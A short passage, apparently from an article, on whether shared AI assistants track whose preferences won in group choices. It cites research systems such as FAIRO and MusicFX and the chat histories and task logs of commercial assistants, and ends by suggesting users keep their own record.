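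It is unclear whether any deployed assistant keeps such a record. Researchers have built systems that do, including FAIRO and one that gives more weight to people whose preferences it recently disregarded. MusicFX, an early music system in a company gym, dealt with repetition by choosing at random among the stations that suited the people exercising. The features that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Wabi describe for their shared assistants include chat histories, saved preferences and, in Claude Tag, a log of who requested each task. That log comes closest, but it doesn't show whose request prevailed when two people wanted different things. Meanwhile, the friends can keep their own record in a shared note and paste it into the chat before each vote.
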